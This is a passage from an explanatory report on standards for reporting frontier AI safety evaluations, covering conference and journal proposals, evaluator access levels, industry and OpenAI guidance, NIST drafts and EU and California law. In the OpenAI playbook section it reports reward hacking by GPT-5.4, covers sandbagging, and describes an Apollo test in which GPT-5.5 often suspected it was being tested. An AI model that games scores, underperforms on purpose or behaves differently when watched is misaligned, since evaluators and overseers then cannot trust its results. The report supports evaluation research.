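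Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the scope of the claim or, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. Two sentences would usually be enough to report all three, for example: "We tested gpt-5.4-mini with reasoning off. Our conclusions concern low-cost models, not the frontier."

However, under the detailed specification of VERSIO-AI, journals would reject papers that omit the version or the date of testing. Gringras and Salahshoor say they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The final rule should include the date, since missing dates are the main reason their own headline figure is so uncertain.

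### Safety claims at a research conference

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to use its power over publication in a similar way. They complain of an "evidential inversion". Outsiders usually can't rerun the test behind a claim that a model poses little biological risk, whereas anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, on which far less depends.

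A May 2026 proposal defines a frontier AI safety claim as a published assertion about the safety, controllability or risk mitigation of a highly capable general-purpose model. A model counts as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, or if the paper containing the claim presents evidence of dangerous capabilities. The claim must be likely to inform governance, standards or procurement. It must also support a conclusion, such as that the model is safe enough to release, so a benchmark score alone doesn't qualify.

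That last condition conflicts with another part of the proposal. Vishwarupe and colleagues also include any paper that reports an evaluation of help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, so that authors can't avoid the rules by claiming to have found nothing. A paper that gave only virology scores, with no conclusion about safety, could be exempt under the condition but covered by this broader rule, and the conference would have to decide which applies.

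Authors would list each safety claim and state which model version they tested, in what environment and with which components, and what remains uncertain. They would then assign each claim to one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Release adds no material risk | Everything needed to rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
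| 2. Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Full materials for approved reviewers, and a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| 3. Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why | Background only, never a claim that a model is below a danger threshold |

The second tier works much like STREAM's attestation rule. The third discourages secrecy, because authors who show their evidence to nobody would have to weaken their conclusion.

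In the first year, the conference would only need to add five questions to its existing checklist for authors. In the second year, a panel of five to seven experts would review the confidential material of at most five papers, spending an estimated 40 to 60 hours of panel time on each paper. Government AI institutes and other trusted organisations would host the material. Panel members would have to withdraw if they had written a paper with any of the authors in the previous five years.

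Labels and sanctions would follow in the third year. Authors who justified their tier poorly would have to revise the paper. If they refused to accept a different tier, the conference would weaken the claim in its summary of the reviews and label the paper "Restricted Claim". If they had requested confidential review without a good-faith reason, it would reject the paper and refer the matter to senior organisers.

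The proposal's worked example suggests that the panel might be too lenient. In it, an invented paper reports that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts. The testers used only simple prompting and gave the model no agent software, and the automated grader disagreed with human graders on about 8 per cent of a sample. The panel still finds the claim "adequately supported within the stated scope" and asks for a note on its limits. That wording is accurate, but hurried readers may overlook the weak elicitation and remember only that experts approved the claim.

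A conference also has power only over papers submitted to it. Anthropic justified the release of Claude Fable 5.1 in a system card, which no conference had to accept. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers value the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true for developers' research papers, but it gives them little reason to submit a system card.

### What outside evaluators can see

Reviewers who read a developer's confidential files still depend on the developer's own tests. Outside evaluators can run new tests, but how much they find depends on their access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels for describing that access, which combine access to the model, information about it and time.

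At access level 1 (AL1), evaluators have "black-box" access, so they can send prompts and read outputs but not look inside the model. They also get a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning and basic information such as its standing instructions. AL2 adds "grey-box" tools, such as further training on the evaluators' own data, and a detailed account of the developer's test methods. AL3 gives "white-box" access to the model's internal workings, along with full reports and transcripts of internal tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results.

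One benefit of AL2 is that evaluators can see the probability the model gives to each possible next token. This removes the random variation between answers, which they would otherwise reduce through repeated runs. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the right option, a single answer is recorded only as right or wrong, but the probabilities show the 30 per cent directly. This works best when the model answers at once, because a long chain of reasoning can lead to different answers each time.

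Deeper access makes leaks more damaging, since the same probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think secure interfaces and confidentiality agreements can address most of this risk, and that developers can already provide AL2.

Evaluators have often had less access than AL1, which includes at least 20 business days, a figure from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator might also have AL2 tools for only five days, which fits none of the levels. Reports should therefore describe the tools, information and time separately instead of giving only a level.

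The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard (2025) sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need enough technical access to assess what they are testing. AEF-1 also recommends giving them relevant information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities, and letting them fine-tune the model if its users can. Charnock and colleagues object that AEF-1 does not specify when each kind of access is necessary, and they try to make such requirements more concrete with their own access levels.

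The table shows who would do the work under each reporting format, with STREAM for comparison.

| Format | Who fills it in | When | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | The developer | When it publishes the model report | Any reader; a third party for withheld details |
| Audit Cards | The auditor, or the developer for an in-house test | With the evaluation report | Independent reviewers, if the auditor arranges a review |
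| Evaluation Cards | Mostly software, from published sources | After publication, with updates | Automated checks, then readers |
| VERSIO-AI | The authors of a paper | When they submit it to a journal | Editors and peer reviewers, if the journal adopts it |
| NeurIPS proposal | The authors of a paper | When they submit it to the conference | Peer reviewers; a confidential panel for sensitive material |
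| Access levels | The developer and the evaluator | When they agree terms, and again in the report | Nobody in particular |

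## What have frontier developers proposed themselves?

Researchers outside the largest AI companies wrote most of those formats, and developers are free to ignore them. Developers have also published their own guidance, much of it through the Frontier Model Forum, which had six member firms in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The Forum collects practices that its members use or are considering, and leaves each firm to choose among them. OpenAI has separately published a playbook for outside evaluators, with more detail on how to set up a test and what conclusions the results can support.

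### The Forum's advice on testing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, drew on interviews and workshops with safety experts from member firms. It advises evaluators to involve specialists in each danger, try several wordings of a prompt, and test both ordinary use and deliberate attacks. It also recommends testing both the model and the whole product, because filters and other safeguards change what a user can get.

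The advice that affects results most is to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with, for example, a web search. Suppose novices get 30 per cent of a hazardous procedure right with a search engine and 38 per cent with a new model. The model adds 8 percentage points, but only 2 if the comparison group can also use last year's models and already scores 36 per cent. Using the second baseline risks the ratchet effect that McCaslin and colleagues warned about. The Forum recommends that experts openly discuss which baseline to use, but doesn't set one.

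The Forum suggests publishing some of a test's prompts so that outsiders can judge the test, and hiding the rest to avoid giving away all the answers. This would be more useful if evaluators reported a separate score for each part. If the two parts are equally hard, a much higher score on the published prompts would suggest that the model had seen them in training.

The Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 report on capability assessments is far more detailed. Besides the relative and bottleneck assessments illustrated by the virology example, it describes threat simulations, in which people attempt a long stretch of an attack scenario using harmless substitutes, with and without the model. A developer might start with a relative assessment, which takes days. If the model is too capable to be cleared that way, the developer might move on to a bottleneck assessment, which takes from a few days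 to a couple of weeks. Threat simulations are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every model.

Much of the report's advice on elicitation is sound. Developers should keep copies of a model that rarely refuse, possibly with extra training in the capability of concern. They should also leave a margin for techniques that people discover after release, and may set a date to retest. The Forum warns that testing models one at a time can miss the risk that an attacker will get ideas from one model and practical help from another.

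The report leaves each firm to set the important numbers. It suggests that expert performance can serve as a rule-out threshold, but acknowledges that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. It gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes worrying enough to require safeguards.

The Forum accepts that preregistration can reduce bias, but adds that it "may sometimes be undesirable" because evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. This supports allowing amendments, as PREP-Eval and medical registries already do. But it is a weak reason not to register, since readers most need to see the original plan when evaluators have changed it.

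### What developers would publish

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 brief on biological evaluations sorts information into three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, models tested, main results, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, in-depth methods, details of elicitation |
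| 3 | Those who need it to make decisions or protect the model | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

Many of the experts wanted developers to publish details of their elicitation, but there was too little agreement to put these in the public tier. The brief instead suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation and the general principles. STREAM requires more than that, so a developer following both would need a third party to attest to the rest.

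Some items can also move between tiers after testing. If a test reveals a weakness that attackers could exploit, the developer may withhold the model's name, and might release more details after fixing the weakness or after a set period, such as 12 months. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer might publish only the overall level of risk. Some experts wanted more disclosure whenever a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. They have a strong case, because outsiders need the details to check whether weak elicitation produced the low score.

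A developer that decides what to publish after seeing the results can cite security concerns to withhold an embarrassing result. It could avoid this by writing down beforehand what it would publish for each possible outcome and giving that list to a third party.

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for standard disclosure norms (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It recommends reporting results separately by language, type of harm and elicitation method, along with how often graders disagreed. A single average can hide a serious gap. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of harmful requests in nine languages and 60 per cent in a tenth, the average is still 95 per cent, but an attacker can use the tenth language.

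The brief also cites a joint test in which several governments translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated graders differed materially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Evaluators therefore need to check an automated grader in every language they use.

### When developers bring in outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs for an outside assessor. In confirmation, assessors check the developer's work by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods or examining how the developer drew its conclusion from the results. In robustness work, they test the model with their own methods. In supplementation, they lend the developer expertise or staff for its internal tests.

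A model report should state whether external experts supplemented the developer's team or checked its conclusions. A virologist who wrote questions for a developer's test, for example, has done only the first. Readers could easily miss the difference if the report only mentions "external experts".

The Forum recommends focusing reruns on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Its example is a model that falls narrowly below a danger threshold, which is the right case to check. Rerunning only results narrowly above a threshold would bias the outcome towards a score below it. A model whose true score is exactly at the threshold has about a 50 per cent chance of scoring below it in one test, but a 75 per cent chance of doing so at least once in two.

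Developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, and the Forum advises giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. It leaves stable funding for assessors and rules for sharing their findings to future work. It also concedes that the lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare.

### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook addresses part of that problem. OpenAI wants each outside evaluator's report to state what kind of claim the test supports, because the right harness depends on the claim.

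| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: the model can do a task when well set up | The strongest credible set-up that a capable user would reasonably use | The tools, effort and budget, and why the set-up is realistic |
| Controlled comparison: one model outperforms another under the same conditions | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen beforehand, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared set-up and its known limitations |
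| Safeguard performance: the protections withstand a given kind of attack | A set-up for the strongest credible attack by the adversary in question | The protections tested, the attackers' approach and their budget |

A test of safeguards has to match the likely attackers' methods and budget. If the testers try only simple prompts, they can claim only that the safeguards resist simple prompts. They may exaggerate the danger if their budget is much larger than any likely attacker's.

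### Why one harness cannot serve both purposes

Harnesses differ in how they handle long tasks. Some use compaction, which keeps the important information from earlier steps when the record gets too long for the model. GPT-5.5 did better with compaction in OpenAI's simulated networks for testing hacking ability. The invented scores below show how this affects the first two kinds of claim.

| | Plain harness | Harness with compaction |
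|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 52% |
| Model B | 45% | 70% |

Suppose an evaluator tests model A with the plain harness and model B with the one that has compaction, and B scores 20 points higher. Those two scores alone don't show how much of the lead comes from the harness. B's own scores on the two harnesses would differ by 25 points. If both models use the same harness, any difference beyond chance comes from how they perform in that set-up.

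A model's ceiling is its highest true success rate across all credible set-ups, so its true rate with any one harness may be lower. If the rule-out threshold is 60 per cent, a developer using only the plain harness would clear model B, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time with that harness, even though an attacker with better software could reach 70 per cent.

Even the comparison holds only for the harness used, since A leads on one and B on the other, so OpenAI's option of a fixed set of harnesses is better than a single shared one. If an evaluator ran both models on both harnesses and published all four scores, readers would see that the ranking depends on the harness. For a danger test, the evaluator would then keep improving the set-up for B.

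OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a good example of a controlled comparison. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for each batch of models. When it expanded its tasks and switched testing software, it announced the change and retested models.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to work that way. This is a sensible minimum. OpenAI further suggests that Codex's open-source version could serve as a shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. This is more questionable, since OpenAI's models may be unusually well suited to OpenAI's software. Including harnesses from several companies would reduce this advantage.

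### Equal budgets can still mislead

The computing budget raises the same difficulty. OpenAI cites the UK hacking test in which a tenfold increase in budget improved performance by up to 59 per cent. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds results from several other benchmarks. On one simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

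Newer models also gain more from a larger budget. AISI measured the length of hacking task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across the past year's models, the upward trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. If the length doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one. Giving every model the same number of tokens can therefore still understate how far ahead the newest ones are.

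Low limits do, however, keep tests affordable and comparable, and AISI notes that until recently extra budget rarely made much difference. They can also keep a test from becoming too easy. METR's (2026) review of ways to measure agents' ability cites an AISI test in which success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high to calculate a time horizon. More computing also doesn't help on every test. On the healthcare benchmark HealthBench, every model levelled off within its usual budget, probably because models had little way to check their own answers.

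METR says a score at a fixed cost is enough if performance levels off early. It says the score at which performance levels off is closer to a ceiling, but that this score doesn't exist if performance keeps rising. AISI recommends reporting the whole curve of performance against cost, so readers can see whether and where performance levels off.

OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of each success. If attempts are independent, this is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. An attack that costs $20 to try and works 4 per cent of the time costs $500 per success on average. Many criminals could afford that, even though a 4 per cent success rate might look reassuring. This calculation works best for hacking and other tasks where success is obvious.

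### Five checks on the result

The playbook lists five problems that can make a score misleading, and OpenAI wants evaluators to look through samples for them in every assessment.

| Problem | Usual effect on the score | What evaluators should check or report |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Too high | Which successes they disqualified and why, and how much this changed the result |
| Contamination: the model has seen the answers or can look them up | Too high | Whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it |
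| Refusals | Too low | How many samples they affected |
| Broken tasks | Usually too low | Wrong answer keys, missing files and unfair scoring |
| Sandbagging: the model underperforms on purpose | Too low | Signs that the model recognised the test, and how it behaved |

OpenAI illustrates reward hacking with the case of GPT-5.4, whose estimated time horizon METR halved. When a test is meant to rule out a danger, problems that lower the score are more serious than those that raise it.

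Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, is the hardest to check. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in situations where it understood that a high score might lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered every question correctly on two versions of the test and scored 99.6 per cent on a third. However, in 52 per cent of the samples with this incentive, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0 per cent of the control samples.

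A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may answer honestly for that reason, so the high scores are weaker evidence than they first appear. But the scores are so close to 100 per cent that the model must also have answered correctly in nearly all the samples where it showed no sign of suspicion. This is somewhat reassuring if the model's written reasoning reveals most of its suspicions. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to this reasoning since GPT-5, and without it Apollo would have had only the scores.

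### What the playbook leaves out

OpenAI doesn't ask evaluators to register a plan. Its closest recommendation is that they choose the harnesses for a comparison beforehand, but readers couldn't confirm that they did. Registration would be especially useful for the five checks, which involve a lot of judgement. Evaluators could search harder for reward hacking when they dislike a high score, or less hard for broken tasks when they like a low one.

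In the playbook, OpenAI also sets no minimum sample size and doesn't ask evaluators to calculate one, so a test with only ten tasks could satisfy every item on the playbook's list. OpenAI doesn't ask for a threshold either. One of its example claims is that a system's safeguards are "sufficient", but an evaluator can make that claim without stating what rate of successful attacks would have been too high.

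OpenAI deliberately leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users, and says these tests need more work. A harness that lets a model work for longer may give it more opportunities to misbehave, so the strongest set-up for measuring ability could change the behaviour evaluators want to observe.

OpenAI's playbook would work well alongside STREAM, which covers thresholds and human baselines but was written for question-and-answer benchmarks in chemistry and biology. The playbook's advice on budgets, harnesses and cheating is more useful for agents that work for hours.

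### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic, Google and Meta contribute to common guidance through the Frontier Model Forum, but their own rules differ considerably. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares members' thresholds for dangerous hacking ability as of January 2026. Anthropic's was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks. Google DeepMind's was the ability to help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. One of Meta's was the ability to automate an entire break-in to a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice.

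Meta's threshold is the easiest to test, because evaluators can build a network secured according to best practice and see whether the model can break in. They would still have to decide what counts as best practice, and the Forum finds limited consensus on that.

The members' choice of tests also varies. The report lists nine public benchmarks that members have cited for hacking ability. Seven appear in only one company's documents, and none appears in more than three. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that readers can rarely compare two developers on the same test. The Forum warns that even when the tests match, differences in elicitation make the results hard to compare. It recommends using all the evidence together to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, though it says nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. Unless a developer decides this beforehand,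 it can give more weight to whichever tests turned out well.

Anthropic's practice includes outside review of its reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on catastrophic risk from models automating AI research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it had described. In the Forum's terms, this is confirmation. Readers can see how an argument changed under criticism, but they cannot tell from the review whether Anthropic chose its tests before or after seeing the results.

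Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the information it redacted was important to its conclusions. Other evaluators could easily add a similar statement to their reports. xAI, which develops the Grok models, did not take part in the pilot and was not among the Forum's six members in June 2026.

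## What do governments and standards bodies ask for?

Most of what governments have written about how to test a model is voluntary, like the Frontier Model Forum's advice. This includes the most detailed guidance, which comes from NIST, the US standards agency, and from an international network of government institutes. Laws in the European Union and California bind developers, but they regulate what developers disclose after a test much more than how they plan it.

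### NIST's draft practices for benchmarks

At the end of January 2026, NIST's centre for AI standards published a draft on evaluating language models with automated benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST described the practices as preliminary and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is mainly for technical staff at developers, third-party evaluators and companies that use AI. As of December 2026, no final version is known.

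The draft has three groups of practices. Evaluators first define their objectives and select benchmarks that suit those objectives. They then design a protocol, run the test, track the results and look for bugs. Finally, they analyse and report the results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through these practices one by one. The draft names the same two sources of uncertainty as Miller's formula: the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of items. It also warns that the calculation may leave out other influences, such as the format of the prompt. A model might score 55 per cent, plus or minus 5 points, on a 400-item test with one prompt and 63 per cent with another, because the first interval would not account for the change in prompt.

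Evaluators should consider publishing results for each item as well as averages, and should qualify their claims. NIST lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. For planning, it offers four design principles: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation (its term for elicitation). The practices that Princeton discusses don't include registering the plan.

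### What the commenters wanted added

The Princeton researchers mainly complained that the draft concentrates on accuracy. They had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. They measured whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes, can tell when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe failures. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers were promoting their own framework and call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

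Consistency matters in tests for dangerous capabilities too. Suppose two agents each average 70 per cent on 100 tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 70 tasks, while the second has a 70 per cent chance on every task. Over five runs of each task, the second agent would succeed every time on only about 17 tasks (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), but at least once on nearly all 100. An attacker who can retry would therefore find the second agent more useful.

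The researchers also found that faulty answer keys can badly distort some measures. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that was confident and right looked overconfident when the key was wrong. After the researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of 18 civil rights and civil society organisations asked NIST to include discrimination in the objectives of tests for housing, lending, employment and similar uses. An evaluator could, for instance, send a model identical requests from buyers of different races and compare the homes it recommends. The Alliance tried the draft guidance on a test of whether models steer homebuyers by race, and concluded that the most consequential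 choice is what to measure, which evaluators decide at the start.

Some of NFHA's practical lessons also apply to a virology test. Its staff read the raw data and found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. They also recommend planning for a replacement grader, because a company might withdraw the model used for grading. The coalition asked NIST to recommend what evaluators should do when a test reveals harm, a question that PREP-Eval also leaves largely open.

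### The international guide

NIST's draft soon influenced guidance abroad. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the agency's AI centre hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and the list of practices they published in February 2026 reflected much of the centre's work. The network completed its first full guide in July 2026.

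The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft and is for third-party evaluators. It says that evaluators who refine a protocol should document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. An entry might read: "We asked for a single letter because we could not read 12 of 70 answers. The tuning score rose from 48 to 57 per cent." From a log of such entries, readers could tell if a team had kept every change that lowered a danger score and reversed every change that raised it.

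The network distinguishes between how a model produces answers and how evaluators judge them. Graders and scoring criteria should always be the same for every model. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another.

One of the guide's checks is too weak, however. A provider may serve a degraded version of a model, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save computing power. To catch this, the guide recommends checking that results on the exploratory set are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores, but that set has only two to five items. If a fault cut a model's success rate from 60 to 40 per cent, its expected score on five items would fall from three to two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Evaluators would need a larger sample. They should also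 investigate scores that match the developer's, or they will tend to correct only those that don't.

The guide excludes a great deal:

- red teaming and other tests of safeguards
- tests of agents, although many of the practices apply to them
- assessments that need specialist expertise
- tests of how a model tends to behave
- human uplift studies
- open-world evaluations
- the design of new tests
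- the interpretation of results

The Virology Capabilities Test would fit within this scope, but the UK's simulated company networks and Active Site's laboratory trial would not. The guide also excludes interpretation, so it doesn't help evaluators set a danger threshold.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises separate articles by members of the network on related questions. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and methods, while withholding hazardous datasets and details of jailbreaks. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to decide first which results would change the next step. It suggests this to save effort, but it would also be a good way to start an analysis plan.

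NIST published two broader drafts in the summer. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026) presents a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests for their own AI systems, from statistical models to agents. The comment period closed on 6 October. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers templates for public documents about AI. It is a "zero draft", an early text meant to give standards bodies a starting point.

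### Rules with legal force

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Frontier AI has no such agreed protocol, so for now the details come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show compliance in another way. Under the Act as adopted, the European Commission can fine these developers from August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

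California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The table compares the Code with SB 53's rules for large developers.

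| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories whose models pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| What they disclose about a test | All results relevant to the risk; the tasks, scoring and elicitation; any comparison with people; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of the results; how far third-party evaluators were involved |
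| Who receives it | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk | The public, on the developer's website |
| When | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office first gets an interim report | By release |
| What they fix beforehand | A framework with measurable risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk | A published framework describing how they set and assess danger thresholds |
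| Registered analysis plan | Not required | Not required |

The Code requires much more detail than SB 53 does, as the invented report on Heron 2 shows. Its developer wrote only that the model averaged 41 per cent on a laboratory test, below expert level, and that the biological risk was therefore low. For that test, this might nearly satisfy SB 53 if the developer added that no outside evaluator took part. The Code would also require the developer to tell the AI Office how it had prompted and scored the model, give the experts' score of 55 per cent, and supply five randomly chosen questions with the model's answers.

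Heron 2's developer would probably still fall short of the Code, because it tried only one prompt and gave the model no tools. The Code requires developers to be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model. A developer that openly reports weak elicitation gets full marks under STREAM but still fails the Code.

Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which are the same three aims as in RAND's suggestions. A test can meet one of these requirements but not another. Rerunning OpenAI's single-answer virology test might well have reproduced the tie between o1 and o3, but if the format hid o3's improvement, the conclusion that they were equally capable would still have lacked internal validity.

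A regulator therefore receives the fullest account of a test, while the public may see only summaries. California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

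### How much the laws fix in advance

Both sets of rules make developers commit to a general framework before a test. A developer could still define a risk tier in its framework, try three answer formats, and then decide which one measures that tier. The Code makes this harder to hide, since the developer must give the AI Office all the relevant results, but the AI Office wouldn't have a dated plan to compare them with.

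The Code does require a model report to describe the conditions under which the developer's reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. These conditions resemble STREAM's falsification conditions. However, a developer can write the conditions in its model report after seeing the scores, and would naturally choose ones that the model hasn't met.

Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework also has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could raise a threshold after a model's score crosses it, release the model, and explain the change a few weeks later. The public would learn of the change, but too late to object before the release. Requiring developers to apply the old threshold to any model they had already begun testing would solve most of this problem.

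SB 53 can make voluntary guidance binding. A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices, and must then comply with that framework. If it promised to follow NIST AI 800-2 or to register its analysis plans, California could penalise it for breaking that promise. But promising less reduces a developer's legal risk, so the law may discourage the specific commitments that would be most useful to outsiders.

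### Plans made in autumn 2026

The UK has chosen to persuade developers instead of compelling them. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. The institute therefore has to be careful about demanding a registered plan or a longer test, because a developer can respond by withdrawing access.

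AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) sets out the institute's next steps. AISI plans to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements. It argues that progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that some risks now emerge while developers are still building a model. A plan registered just before release would come too late for those risks, so developers would have to write the plan before training ends or before their own staff start using the model.

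In the United States, NIST began work on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, one of the subjects that the international guide leaves out. On 24 November it published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due by 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. An executive order in September told federal agencies to use the term, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

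In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies and officials can still use an unpublished framework, but outsiders can't check whether a developer followed it.

Companies signed a separate set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027 for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules.

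The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to apply. Until then, they could at least check whether each company followed its own framework. The standards could require companies to time-stamp their test plans and log every change. An auditor with access to those records could check the order of events without publishing hazardous details.

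## How far have developers adopted these standards?

Developers disclosed some of what STREAM requires before STREAM existed. OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3, for example, gave human experts' scores on the virology test four months before STREAM version 1 came out. A developer can meet a standard's requirements without naming it. It can also name a standard and follow it badly, or let outsiders check its tests while publishing little about them. The number of companies that endorse a standard would therefore be a poor guide to how much readers learn from their reports.

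### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. Two analysts separately scored most of the chemical and biological benchmarks in those reports. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the study measures how close ordinary practice already was to the standard.

For each criterion, Reed and colleagues recorded the best result that any test in any report achieved. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and eight of those 16 were fully met. These totals combine the strongest parts of three reports. No single report did that well, and individual tests did much worse.

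| Report | Published | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | ProtocolQA (open-ended questions about laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | Long-form questions about biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | LAB-Bench (its best-reported test) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | Virology and weapons-knowledge tests (its joint best) | 5 of 19 |

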